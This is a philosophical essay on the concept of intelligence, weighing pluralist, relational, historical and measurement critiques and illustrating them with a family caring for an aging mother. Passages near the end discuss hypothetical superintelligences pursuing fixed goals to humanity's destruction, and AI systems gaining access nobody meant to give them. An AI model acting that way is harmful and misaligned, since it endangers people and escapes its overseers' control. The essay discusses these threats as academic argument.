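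Crane's account explains why people disagree about what to include in intelligence, and why he calls the use of "intelligence" for IQ performance a narrow stipulation. But his conclusion about scales doesn't follow from it, because judging something as good or bad often means comparing it with other things. "Healthy" is also an evaluative word, and a marathon runner is healthier than a patient with pneumonia, even if nobody can rank a person with asthma against one with a bad back.

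### When every creature counts as intelligent

Kelly points out that evolution has no ladder with people at the top. Every living species comes from the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as people. He argues that there is no ladder of intelligence either, and challenges readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

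The squirrel is a good example of an uneven profile of abilities, but the comparison with evolution leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. Kelly's list of equally evolved species includes ferns, so the same reasoning would imply that a fern and a fox can't be compared in intelligence.

Oldenburg and colleagues state the general problem. If intelligence means whatever ways of processing information let a creature succeed in its own surroundings, and no other standard is allowed, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and calling one intelligent tells us only that it has survived. On the strictest version, two species cannot even be compared, because the only fair standard for each is its own body and environment.

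One suggestion is that pluralists can give up the general word "intelligence" and ask more specific questions, such as how dangerous a system is to others, how efficiently it works in its environment, or how inventive it is compared with other systems. Each of these describes a relation between particular systems and does not assume a universal scale. These questions may well be more useful to someone deciding whether to release an AI system. But "dangerous" and "inventive" also cover many different things, so anyone comparing two systems on them will have to weigh one kind of danger or invention against another.

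Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition avoids the problem in another way, by allowing degrees of intelligence. Even the simplest thing that uses information to reach a goal has a little intelligence, and something that can reach more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment has more general intelligence. A fox therefore counts as more intelligent than a fern, but only because the definition compares the range of goals and environments each can handle. The strictest pluralists reject this rough ranking.

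## The view that human intelligence includes living with others

Pluralists who compare ants, foxes and people usually treat intelligence as something one creature applies to its surroundings. Other critics start from what people do for one another. They hold that human intelligence includes living with others, in the sense of sharing a life with them. This involves care, mutual dependence and answerability as well as measurable social abilities.

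One example is a family deciding how to care for an ailing parent. Margaret is 84, lives alone and has had two bad falls. Her daughter Ruth lives nearby, and her son Daniel lives four hours away. The three of them have to choose between paid help at home, a move to Ruth's house and a care home. Much of this is ordinary problem-solving about money, medicines and stairs. But Ruth and Daniel also have to work out what matters most to their mother, and she has to be able to trust them while they do it. These critics count this understanding and trust as part of intelligence too.

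### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness (*deinotes*) is the ability to find and do whatever leads to a given goal. He thinks it deserves praise if the goal is good and is mere villainy if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) requires cleverness but also includes judging well what is worth doing.

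Suppose Daniel wants to settle the matter cheaply by the end of the month. He finds the least expensive home with a free bed, persuades Ruth and gets Margaret to sign. That is clever, and he may have made no mistake in how he pursued his goal. Someone with practical wisdom would have asked whether a quick, cheap settlement was the right goal. On Legg and Hutter's definition, Daniel is no less intelligent for not asking.

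Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it deals with particular situations and getting to know enough of them takes years. He also distinguished practical wisdom from good understanding (*sunesis*), which judges correctly what other people say about a practical matter but does not settle what to do. For example, a neighbour might understand Margaret's situation perfectly but have no decision to make about it.

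Scholars disagree about whether practical wisdom judges ends. Aristotle also writes that good character makes the target right and practical wisdom finds the way to it, which makes practical wisdom sound like cleverness in a well-brought-up person. A common answer is that many ends are too vague to act on. Margaret, Ruth and Daniel would all agree to "whatever is best for Margaret". The hard part is deciding whether that means fewer falls, more company or her own kitchen and garden, which is a judgement about ends even though nobody has given up the original one. Aristotle adds that nobody can be practically wise without being good, so on his account this part of intelligence can't be separated from character.

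### Problems and skills that come with a human life

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to a similar view through his own work. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that intelligence is meaningless without a frame of reference, because a creature is intelligent only relative to a way of life and the problems that come with it. He thought the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, as in IQ tests, had caused great harm.

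Weizenbaum accepted that computers might become intelligent in some sense, and even learn from experience. He expected their intelligence to be alien to us, because a computer can't face human problems as people do. A program that recommends a care home has to match a person to a bed, while Ruth has to cope with the decline of someone who once looked after her, knowing that she will grow old herself. The pluralist makes the same point about ants and path planning.

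However, people do get good help from those who don't share their problem, such as oncologists who have never had cancer. Weizenbaum's argument is more convincing about which decisions we should hand over to machines than about which ones machines could get right, and he cared more about the first question. He wrote that computers ought not to do certain tasks, such as judging in court or treating psychiatric patients, even if engineers found a way to make it possible.

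The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus put more weight on skill and the body. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked the assumption, common in AI at the time, that intelligent behaviour consists of applying rules to explicit facts. Beginners do follow rules, but experts see what a situation calls for without working it out. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes how a learner driver first changes gear at a fixed speed, then also listens to the engine, and after enough practice simply drives. A nurse helping Margaret out of a chair can likewise feel from Margaret's grip that she is about to fall, when reasoning about it would take too long.

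Dreyfus thought that having a body also solves the problem of relevance. There are endless facts about Margaret's house, but anyone who has carried shopping upstairs with a sore knee knows which ones matter. Someone would have to specify those facts for a computer with no body or needs.

Half of Dreyfus's argument has held up well. Handwritten rules did not work well for producing flexible behaviour, and today's language models learn from examples. The same models weaken his other claim, that intelligence requires a body, because they learn a great deal about what matters in human situations from text alone. If you ask one about an old person's house, it will mention the stairs. Dreyfus could correctly reply that people with bodies wrote the text, but this shows only that somebody needed a body, not that every intelligent system does.

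### Two Vatican documents

In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from its offices for doctrine and for culture and education, the Vatican objects to the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and machines. AI researchers use the word functionally, to mean producing appropriate responses by whatever method, and the Vatican gives the Turing test as an example. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person.

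Following Thomas Aquinas, the Vatican describes two ways that a single human intelligence works. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning towards a judgement, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which reasoning needs as a starting point. The Vatican also treats willing, loving, choosing and desiring as part of being rational. Its examples of intelligence include an artisan who can see a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say.

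Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, explains in Commonweal that the Vatican's case has three parts: human intelligence goes far beyond calculation, is embodied, and is relational. The Vatican holds that people exercise intelligence in relationships and express it most fully through dialogue, collaboration and solidarity. Readers don't have to be Catholic to accept much of this, although the claim that the intellect belongs to a soul depends on faith.

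The Vatican concludes that AI can simulate empathy but cannot have it, because emotions reflect how a whole person relates to the world, with the body playing a central role. On this account, a person could hear exactly what she needs from a chatbot and still receive no empathy, because the definition depends on what is speaking rather than what it says. Test results therefore can't refute the claim or help persuade anyone who doubts the definition.

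Banchoff accepts the sharp distinction between human and machine intelligence but thinks the Vatican has not fully dealt with how well machines will come to simulate caring people. He thinks the statement about empathy is true for now but is far from certain it will stay true. Alexander Filipović, in a commentary also called *Antiqua et nova*, objects that people have always needed tools to get at the truth, and that relationships with machines also change how we see ourselves and the world. If human intelligence is relational, someone has to explain which relations count. For example, Ruth may understand her mother better after talking things through with a chatbot, even if the chatbot understands nothing.

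The Vatican is less clear about whether people and machines belong on one scale. It calls the computational abilities of AI only a fraction of the capacities of the human mind, which suggests a single list of capacities, of which people have more. It then calls AI's capacities "incomparable" with the human ability to grasp reality. Taken literally, this means that people have a different kind of ability from machines rather than more intelligence. The second claim fits the rest of the argument better.

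Neither claim makes a person's worth depend on intelligence. The Vatican warns that comparing human intelligence too closely with AI leads us to value people for the work they can do. It holds that people who cannot use their abilities, including an older person who is suffering, keep their full dignity. Margaret's children would owe her just as much if she did worse on a memory test every year.

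Leo XIV (2026) discusses AI in Chapter Three, "Technology and Dominance", of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He presents AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and covers responsibility, transparency and governance. He then turns to what must not be lost. He discusses transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, and posthumanism, which no longer puts human beings at the centre, alongside "the limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person". For Leo XIV, what is authentically "more than human" comes from grace. The chapter ends with Augustine's image of two cities and two loves, which contrasts the love of God with the love of self.

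Leo names limits together with the heart and grandeur of a person, suggesting that limits are more than a shortfall on some scale. Needing help can only lower a person's score on a measure of success at goals, but in Margaret's family it also brings the three of them together.

### Mencius and Dewey

Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, reaches a similar position from Confucian thought. City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* reports his observation that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, never decided that playing Go mattered, and that someone else set its objective. Bai thinks modern Western accounts of intelligence often favour language and abstract reasoning, whereas the Confucian philosopher Mencius emphasised compassion and responsiveness to others.

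Bai therefore proposes a "Mencian test", and asks whether an AI that recognised suffering and produced the perfect compassionate response would show moral intelligence or only a very convincing simulation of it. In the fourth century BC, Mencius imagined a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He wrote that anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not in order to win favour with the parents or a good name among the neighbours. His example is about motive. A Mencian test is therefore much harder to run than a Turing test, because a judge who sees only the response can't tell compassion from a wish for praise.

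Mencius held that people are born with four moral beginnings, which they must cultivate. Compassion is the beginning of benevolence, and a sense of right and wrong is the beginning of wisdom. For him, as for Aristotle, wisdom is partly a moral achievement. Bai likewise argues that moral judgement depends on practical wisdom, moral feeling and learning through interaction, and that no rulebook could be large enough to replace it.

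In the same exchange, the philosopher Sebastian Sunday Grève of Peking University drew on Dharmakirti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, to suggest a test that gives more weight to how an agent perceives, acts and learns among other beings. Paul Scherz, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, argued that repeated work builds attention, patience, judgement and care, so automating the work may remove the conditions in which people develop them. If an app manages all of Margaret's care, Ruth may never learn what her mother's bad days look like. Researchers could check Scherz's claim by comparing families who use such tools with families who don't.

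Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, make a secular and political case that draws on feminist scholarship. Like Tim Crane, they hold that "intelligence" both describes and evaluates, a kind of concept philosophers call "thick". Any definition of AGI, even one that looks technical, therefore involves choices about what is valuable. They object to two of these choices in particular.

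One choice is individualism. Most AI benchmarks measure single systems, usually working alone. The other is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with that ability could disagree with its designers about goals, and whether anyone wants such a machine is a question of values.

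Their alternative comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as the use of social intelligence to solve practical problems. They cite work by the economist Bina Agarwal on groups that manage community forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but many groups allowed one member per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had housework to do. Leaving women out made the groups less fair and less effective at protecting the forests. Margaret's family could make the same mistake by meeting without her, or without the paid carer who sees her every morning.

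Individual reasoning, however good, doesn't make up for someone's absence from the group's discussions, which supports the view that some intelligence belongs to groups. But the forest example supports the criticism of individualism more than the criticism of instrumental intelligence. The groups already had the goal of protecting forests, so their failure could be detected by measuring how well they achieved it.

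### Four parts of living with others

These accounts of living with others combine understanding people, caring about them, being answerable to them, and sharing a life in which each person can be hurt or helped. We can separate these things, and a performance test, which looks only at what someone does in set situations, could detect some of them better than others.

| Part | In Margaret's family | What a performance test could detect |
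|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Ruth can tell when "I don't mind" means that Margaret does mind | Nearly all of it |
| Caring about them | Daniel wants his mother to be content, whether or not anyone thanks him | Strong signs, especially when care is costly |
| Being answerable to them | Margaret can demand reasons from her children and hold them to their promises | Whether they explain and make amends, but not whether they owe it to her |
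| Sharing a life in which each can be hurt or helped | A bad decision would damage all three of them | Only its effects on the other parts |

Understanding is the easiest to test. Margaret could privately rate ten possible arrangements, and Ruth, Daniel and a language model could each predict her ratings. The closest predictions would win, and those could be the model's. Psychologists have built more careful tests of social abilities, and researchers now give some of them to machines.

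We can test for care by changing the incentives, as Mencius did in his example. If Daniel visits his mother every week while he expects to inherit her house, and stops when he learns that it will go to Ruth, this suggests that he was visiting for the house. If he keeps coming, we have some evidence that he cares, although he may hope that his mother will change her mind. A test can therefore expose a lack of care more easily than it can prove care. People face the same limit with their friends, whom they judge by years of conduct. This counts somewhat against the idea that care lies beyond any test, since conduct over many years is a kind of performance.

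Answerability is different because two people can do the same things and only one of them be answerable. For example, Ruth might hold a power of attorney over her mother Margaret's money, while a neighbour helps with the bills out of kindness. Both keep careful records and explain what they have paid. But Margaret can cancel Ruth's authority, take her to court, and blame her for stopping in a way that she couldn't blame the neighbour. The difference is in what Margaret is entitled to demand of each of them, which a lawyer could find in the documents but nobody could see from the bookkeeping alone.

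The Vatican therefore insists that people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI. It describes responsibility as care for others, which is "more than simply accounting for results achieved". If a program recommends the wrong home, Margaret can complain to its maker or to the child who followed the advice, but complaining to the program would achieve nothing.

The last part is mostly facts about people's lives. Ruth will lose sleep, and perhaps her job, if she chooses badly, and Margaret may lose her home. The help is also mutual, since Daniel still rings his mother when he has had a bad week. A test might detect that people who have lived together understand each other unusually well, but a stranger with an excellent memory and a detailed file on the family might score the same.

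### Whether success at goals already covers it

A defender of Legg and Hutter can reply that their definition already includes social success. An environment can contain other agents, so anyone who misreads people or breaks promises will get less reward in it. If Daniel tricks his mother into signing, she may refuse to cooperate next time. We could even make the reward depend on Margaret's opinion by asking her a year later how well her children have treated her.

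A measure of success at goals can cover all of understanding and much of the behaviour that care and answerability lead to. This answers part of the criticism, since it means that critics who claim such measures cannot include social life at all are wrong.

In Legg and Hutter's own formula, however, social success adds almost nothing to the score. The formula gives very little weight to environments that need long descriptions, and one containing a realistic person presumably needs a very long one. Measures that use a chosen list of tasks could give social success more weight, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that most benchmarks involve no other people.

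Choosing the reward raises a more basic problem. Suppose Margaret, whose memory is failing, forgets that Daniel tricked her and gives him full marks a year later. Either the measure counts this as a success, or its designer has to add that deceiving her was wrong whatever she now thinks. The designer can add any number of such corrections, but each one requires a judgement about what a good outcome is. The measure therefore relies on the designer's practical wisdom and does not test whether the agent has any.

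### Whether care and answerability are intelligence at all

Others reply that care and answerability are virtues or relations, and that calling them intelligence only causes confusion. If a brilliant physicist were indifferent to his own children, most people would call him selfish but no less intelligent. Cyril Burt's definition of intelligence makes the same distinction.

The reply is hard to answer for the last two of the four parts, because if intelligence is something a person has, a change in that person's relationships alone can't change it. If Daniel emigrates and loses touch, he no longer shares a life with his mother, but he has not lost any ability. Ruth would not become less intelligent if Margaret cancelled her power of attorney.

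The Vatican's wording partly avoids this problem, because it describes relationships as where people exercise intelligence and where it is most fully expressed. A violinist's skill doesn't include the rest of the orchestra, but she may never show all of it alone. On this reading, living with others is the setting in which people develop their intelligence and put it to its most important uses, which is easier to defend than the claim that living with others is part of intelligence.

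Care has a better claim to be part of intelligence, because it affects what people notice. Ruth realises that her mother has stopped ringing in the evenings because she can no longer read the numbers on the phone. An indifferent visitor with equally good eyesight would have missed this. Sceptics can answer that curiosity also makes people notice things, yet we usually say it helps intelligence without being part of it. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how hard it is to separate motive from ability in practice. A test based only on results gives the same score to someone who never notices for lack of interest and someone who can't notice.

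Identifying the cognitive tasks first and leaving everything else to ethics is equally hard. Melanie Mitchell has observed in the magazine *Undark* that cognitive tasks do not separate cleanly from physical and social ones. Planning Margaret's medicines, for example, involves all three. She takes eight tablets at four times of day, some of them only with food, and a program can produce a timetable in a second. But whether the timetable works depends on whether her fingers can open the bottles and whether she will admit to skipping a dose. Ruth may learn about the skipped doses only because her mother trusts her.

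Mitchell's point is a problem for definitions of AGI, such as Google DeepMind's, that cover "most cognitive tasks" and leave out physical ones. It implies that a system without trust or care may fail at tasks that everyone agrees are cognitive, though it doesn't make trust or care forms of intelligence.

This objection is weaker against judging ends than against care. Deciding what "best for Margaret" means involves weighing reasons, drawing on experience and noticing when a conclusion doesn't fit the case. These are intellectual activities, and people can do them well or badly. The difficulty of scoring them isn't a good enough reason to leave them out of a definition of intelligence.

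### Intelligence that can question its goals

Whether judging ends belongs to intelligence also matters for arguments about the danger of AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. It has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

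The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. If both premises are true, such a machine could be superintelligent and turn everything, including us, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to any given goal, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness.

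Müller and Cannon see a problem with the argument even if "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they find the second premise implausible, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as pointless, and a machine that greatly exceeds people in every domain of interest should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first premise. Programs already play Go far better than any person but have no information about anything outside the game, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a system could ever go beyond it. They still think that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very great damage.

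The Go example is inconclusive because a Go program is good in only one environment. Legg and Hutter require an agent to be good at reaching goals in a wide range of environments, and such an agent would also have to deal with people and off switches.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, but thinks it would rarely change that goal. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would judge whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more of them.

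Häggström allows that a machine would give up its goal in special cases. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promise it 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip machine would then give up its goal for the sake of paperclips. Even this reflection serves the old goal, so Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

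Müller and Cannon had also complained that the usual picture is arbitrary. In it, a superintelligent Go player can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but cannot realise that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström answers that the machine could consider the second thought and reject it as false, because to this machine "bad" means winning fewer games. He argues that more intelligence should make us less likely to believe falsehoods. He suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. He compares the machine's dedication to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

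This answer depends on whether "bad" can have a meaning that doesn't vary with the speaker's goals, as moral realists believe. Müller and Cannon tried to avoid taking sides on moral realism. Häggström admits that it leaves some issues unsettled but thinks the argument for risk still deserves to be taken seriously.

The addict is an odd model for superior intelligence, since Aristotle would have called him clever at best. But Häggström only needs to show that such a machine is possible, and being able to reason about ethics doesn't guarantee acting on the result. Daniel could write an excellent essay on what children owe their parents and still choose the cheapest bed. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence should be able to question its goals, but this doesn't establish that it would end up with good ones.

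Häggström's argument also has a gap, because he assumes an agent that judges every alternative by one fixed final goal. Ruth wants her mother to be safe, but she also wants to keep her job and be fair to Daniel. None of these goals gives her a standard for ranking the others, so she has to reflect to find out what she wants most. Whether powerful machines turn out more like Ruth or the paperclip maker depends on how people build and train them, so no one can settle the question in advance by defining intelligence.

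## The case for giving up the word

If defining intelligence settles so little, one remedy is to stop applying the word to machines. Some critics favour this because of what people have done with the concept, and others because they think it adds nothing to a description of what a system can do. Either reason could hold without the other. Chemists dropped the concept of phlogiston, a substance they once thought escaped from burning things, because it explained nothing, although it had harmed no one. Conversely, a concept with a shameful history may still be useful to science.

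### Ranking people

Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Aristotle, who distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom, also argued in the *Politics* that anyone who lacks reason is a slave by nature. This idea had less influence over the next two thousand years, when Christians valued piety above mental aptitude and kings claimed to rule by divine or inherited right. Europeans revived it from the seventeenth century on to justify their colonies.

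The English scientist Francis Galton tried to give the ranking a scientific basis in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He sorted people into lettered grades of natural ability. Compared with his own countrymen, he rated the ancient Athenians nearly two grades higher and Black people about two grades lower. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving a population by influencing who has children.

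Alfred Binet, who devised his 1905 test to help struggling schoolchildren, warned that it did not strictly measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities can't be laid end to end like lengths. He claimed only that it ranked children, an ordinal scale in Stevens's terms, and thought that was enough for practical purposes. In 1909 he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of those who called a person's intelligence a fixed quantity, and recommended exercises in attention and memory to raise it.

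The American psychologists who took up his test ignored the warning. Henry Goddard, who ran research at a New Jersey institution for people then called feeble-minded, translated the test in 1908. In 1913 he sent assistants to test immigrants at Ellis Island, and later reported that between 79% and 87% of the Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian people they tested were feeble-minded. The sample was small, the immigrants answered through interpreters, and many had never gone to school. Lewis Terman of Stanford published a longer version of the test, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. He predicted that further research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

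During the First World War, psychologists tested about 1.75 million United States Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, as we would expect if the tests depended on knowing English and American customs. Brigham concluded instead that the more recent immigrants came from inferior stock. He withdrew his analysis in 1930, and by then Goddard had also given up much of his earlier view.

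Intelligence tests supplied evidence for sterilising people in America, although they did not start the practice. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, before Goddard translated Binet's test. In 1924, Virginia officials chose a young woman called Carrie Buck to test their new law. On the Stanford-Binet, she scored a mental age of nine and her mother scored under eight. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Carrie's daughter. A social worker had judged her abnormal at seven months old, but she later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

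The link with immigration policy is weaker. The Immigration Act of 1924 severely restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe, and Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to such laws. But in 1983 Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reported that speakers mentioned the test results only once in more than 600 pages of congressional debate. Herrnstein was not a neutral observer, and he later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a controversial book about IQ and class, but anyone can check the count. Many supporters of the act had also wanted restrictions since long before the Army's testing began.

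### Whether the history counts against the concept

The history does not settle whether the concept is valid. Galton also introduced correlation, and nobody suggests that statisticians should give it up. Nor does Binet's kinder purpose make his test accurate. Cave accepts this and takes no position on the science of general intelligence. He calls abandoning the word "quixotic" and asks only that people recognise the judgements it carries.

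Critics answer that the ranking continues in how the word is used today. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", the 2023 paper that described GPT-4 as an early AGI, took its definition of intelligence from a statement that Linda Gottfredson wrote in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, and that 52 researchers signed. The same statement describes average differences in IQ between racial groups. The definition mentions reasoning, planning, learning and similar abilities but not race, and we could use it without the rest of the statement. Still, its use in the paper is a recent case of AI researchers borrowing from the literature the critics object to.

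Cave also cites a survey showing that academic fields that prize brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. This correlation could have many causes, but in follow-up experiments by Lin Bian and colleagues in 2018, women showed less interest in opportunities described as needing intellectual talent than in ones described as needing dedication. Praising raw intellect can therefore discourage people, though we can't tell from these studies whether calling a machine intelligent does so.

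Cave also suggests, more speculatively, that affluent white men may worry most about superintelligence because their position has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence. Even if he is right about their motives, those motives have no bearing on whether the danger is real, just as Galton's motives have no bearing on whether correlation is valid.

*How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* argues more broadly that comparisons between AI and people often follow social hierarchies. Early researchers who called computers "servants" or "slaves" usually expected them to do only menial and mindless work, which implied that human servants were mindless too. This is a good argument against careless comparisons with people, but it applies less to comparisons between two programs.

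In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the more sweeping charge that the values behind the push for AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenics' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded). TESCREAL is their acronym for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of their paper, reports that they trace these ideologies to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and quote offensive statements by leading figures.

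Brennan asks in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label tells us anything. Quotations can show that particular people hold these views, but a shared ancestry can't show that everyone who works on AGI does, and Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many do not. Their second argument, which does not depend on ancestry, is that engineers can't design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do anything, because nobody has specified what it should and should not be used for. This is an objection to building AGI, so changing the name wouldn't answer it.

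Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and recommends "automation" instead, which prompts people to ask what is being automated, who benefits and who is responsible. The word works well for a program that screens job applications, but less well for comparing two such programs. "More automated" describes how much human work a program replaces, and a bad program can replace as much as a good one.

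New words also tend to acquire the meaning of the words they replace. Goddard coined "moron" in 1910 as a technical term for an adult with a mental age between eight and twelve. It became an insult, and so did later replacements such as "retarded". If people continue to rank one another by mental ability, they will use whatever word is available.

### Generality instead of intelligence

The scientific argument does not depend on the history. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), who also contrasted realists with pluralists, propose that researchers evaluate AI systems by their generality rather than their intelligence. They point out that models' scores on the ARC puzzles do not closely follow their scores on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. A test of intelligence that predicts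 neither well is not much use to someone choosing a model. However, the comparison shows only that scores on these particular tests are not closely related, and users may vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out.

Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI:

- **Generality:** a system should do well at a wide range of tasks.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
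- **Realism:** success comes from a real underlying capacity called intelligence.

They argue that evaluation needs only generality. A model M gets a score f(t) between 0 and 1 on each task t, and its generality is its average score on tasks drawn from some distribution Q. A stability score uses a fixed list of tasks instead. Realism adds that the model has an internal representation I, and that a separate function for each task turns I into a score.

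In their illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and the robot learns something that transfers between them. The second trains a robot only on handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails because their demands are incompatible.

The setup guarantees the result, because the second engineer's robot never practises polo. The first robot is also an awkward example for Dhar and colleagues, because if it has learned something that transfers to every sport, a realist could call that athletic intelligence.

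Their formal version of realism can't be false, because it places no limits on the functions that relate I to task scores. I could be a serial number unique to each model, and each task's function could map that number to the model's score, so any set of results would fit. To make realism testable, we could require that I is a single number and that a higher I never lowers the score on any task. P and R would then be a counterexample, since each beat the other at one task.

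Dhar and colleagues also reply to realists that overlapping tasks can explain correlations between scores, so by Occam's razor, we should leave intelligence out. This resembles Thomson's explanation of *g*, and it is a good reason not to treat intelligence as a hidden cause. But AI researchers could still use "intelligence" as a summary of scores, as some psychologists use *g*. Legg and Hutter, whose definition Dhar and colleagues cite as an example of the generality view, already measure intelligence as an average over environments.

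### Two problems in the mathematics

An average can hide important differences. One model might fail at a few very easy tasks and another at a few very hard ones, yet both have the same average. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot each model's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks, h, and measure how spread out the successes are:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. Generality is Γ = 1/S. A high Γ is meant to indicate that a model succeeds reliably up to some level of difficulty, after which its success rate declines cleanly.

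The formula doesn't do this. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder. Its S² is 83.3, so its Γ is about 0.11. A second model that solves every task up to difficulty 20 has an S² of 667 and a Γ of only about 0.04, even though it can do more. A third model that solves just half the tasks at each level up to 10 gets about 0.15, the highest of the three. Measuring how steeply success falls off with difficulty would avoid this problem, since the first two models would tie.

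The other formal claim is that testing a model on n tasks, with m examples of each, reduces the error in estimating its overall performance by a factor of about √n compared with testing it on one. The proof first derives an error with two parts, one shrinking as 1/√m and the other as 1/√n. It then replaces their sum with 1/√(nm), which does not follow. With 25 tasks and 100 examples of each, and ignoring constants, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while the replacement is 0.02. Using more tasks gives a better estimate, for the same reason that a pollster should question people in more than one town, but this is true of any average over tasks, whether we call it generality or intelligence.

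The problem of weighting also remains, because someone has to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks" and allow it to change as people find new uses for AI. That is more flexible than a fixed list, but someone still has to decide what the sample should represent. Plotting success against difficulty doesn't avoid the choice. If a model writes code perfectly and can't translate at all, its success rate at each difficulty depends on the share of coding tasks at that level.

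### Giving up AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also object to generality, at least when nobody defines it. They list eight senses of "generality" in machine learning. It can mean handling many tasks, many goals or many kinds of data, or handling tasks that were not in the training data. It can also mean being trainable for any task, which is different from already being able to do many. A system could improve in one of these senses and get worse in another.

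Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The term suggests an agreement that doesn't exist, encourages badly specified experiments, and makes political choices look technical. It also helps goals catch on because of money or luck, lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, and excludes people from choosing the goals. They would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

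Their case against AGI as a single goal is stronger than any case they make for banning the word. They acknowledge that disagreement over a concept can be useful, as with privacy, whose meaning people have to keep rethinking as technology changes. The shared goal they suggest, if researchers need one, is "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

### Capability and power

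In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give another reason for avoiding the word "intelligence". They doubt that it has a clear meaning across species. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and criticise the habit of treating it like a separate species. They think its effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like people of 20,000 years ago, but can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge.

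They therefore separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what it can bring about in the world. A program that writes perfect bank transfers has no power over anyone's money until a bank connects it to accounts. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to exercise real-world power.

A system that is good at persuasion or hacking might also use that capability to gain power, by obtaining access that nobody meant to give it. The safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology* include monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege" (giving a program only the access its job requires). They make it harder for a system to turn capability into power, but how well they work depends partly on how capable the system is. The distinction between capability and power is still useful because it lets us ask about each separately.

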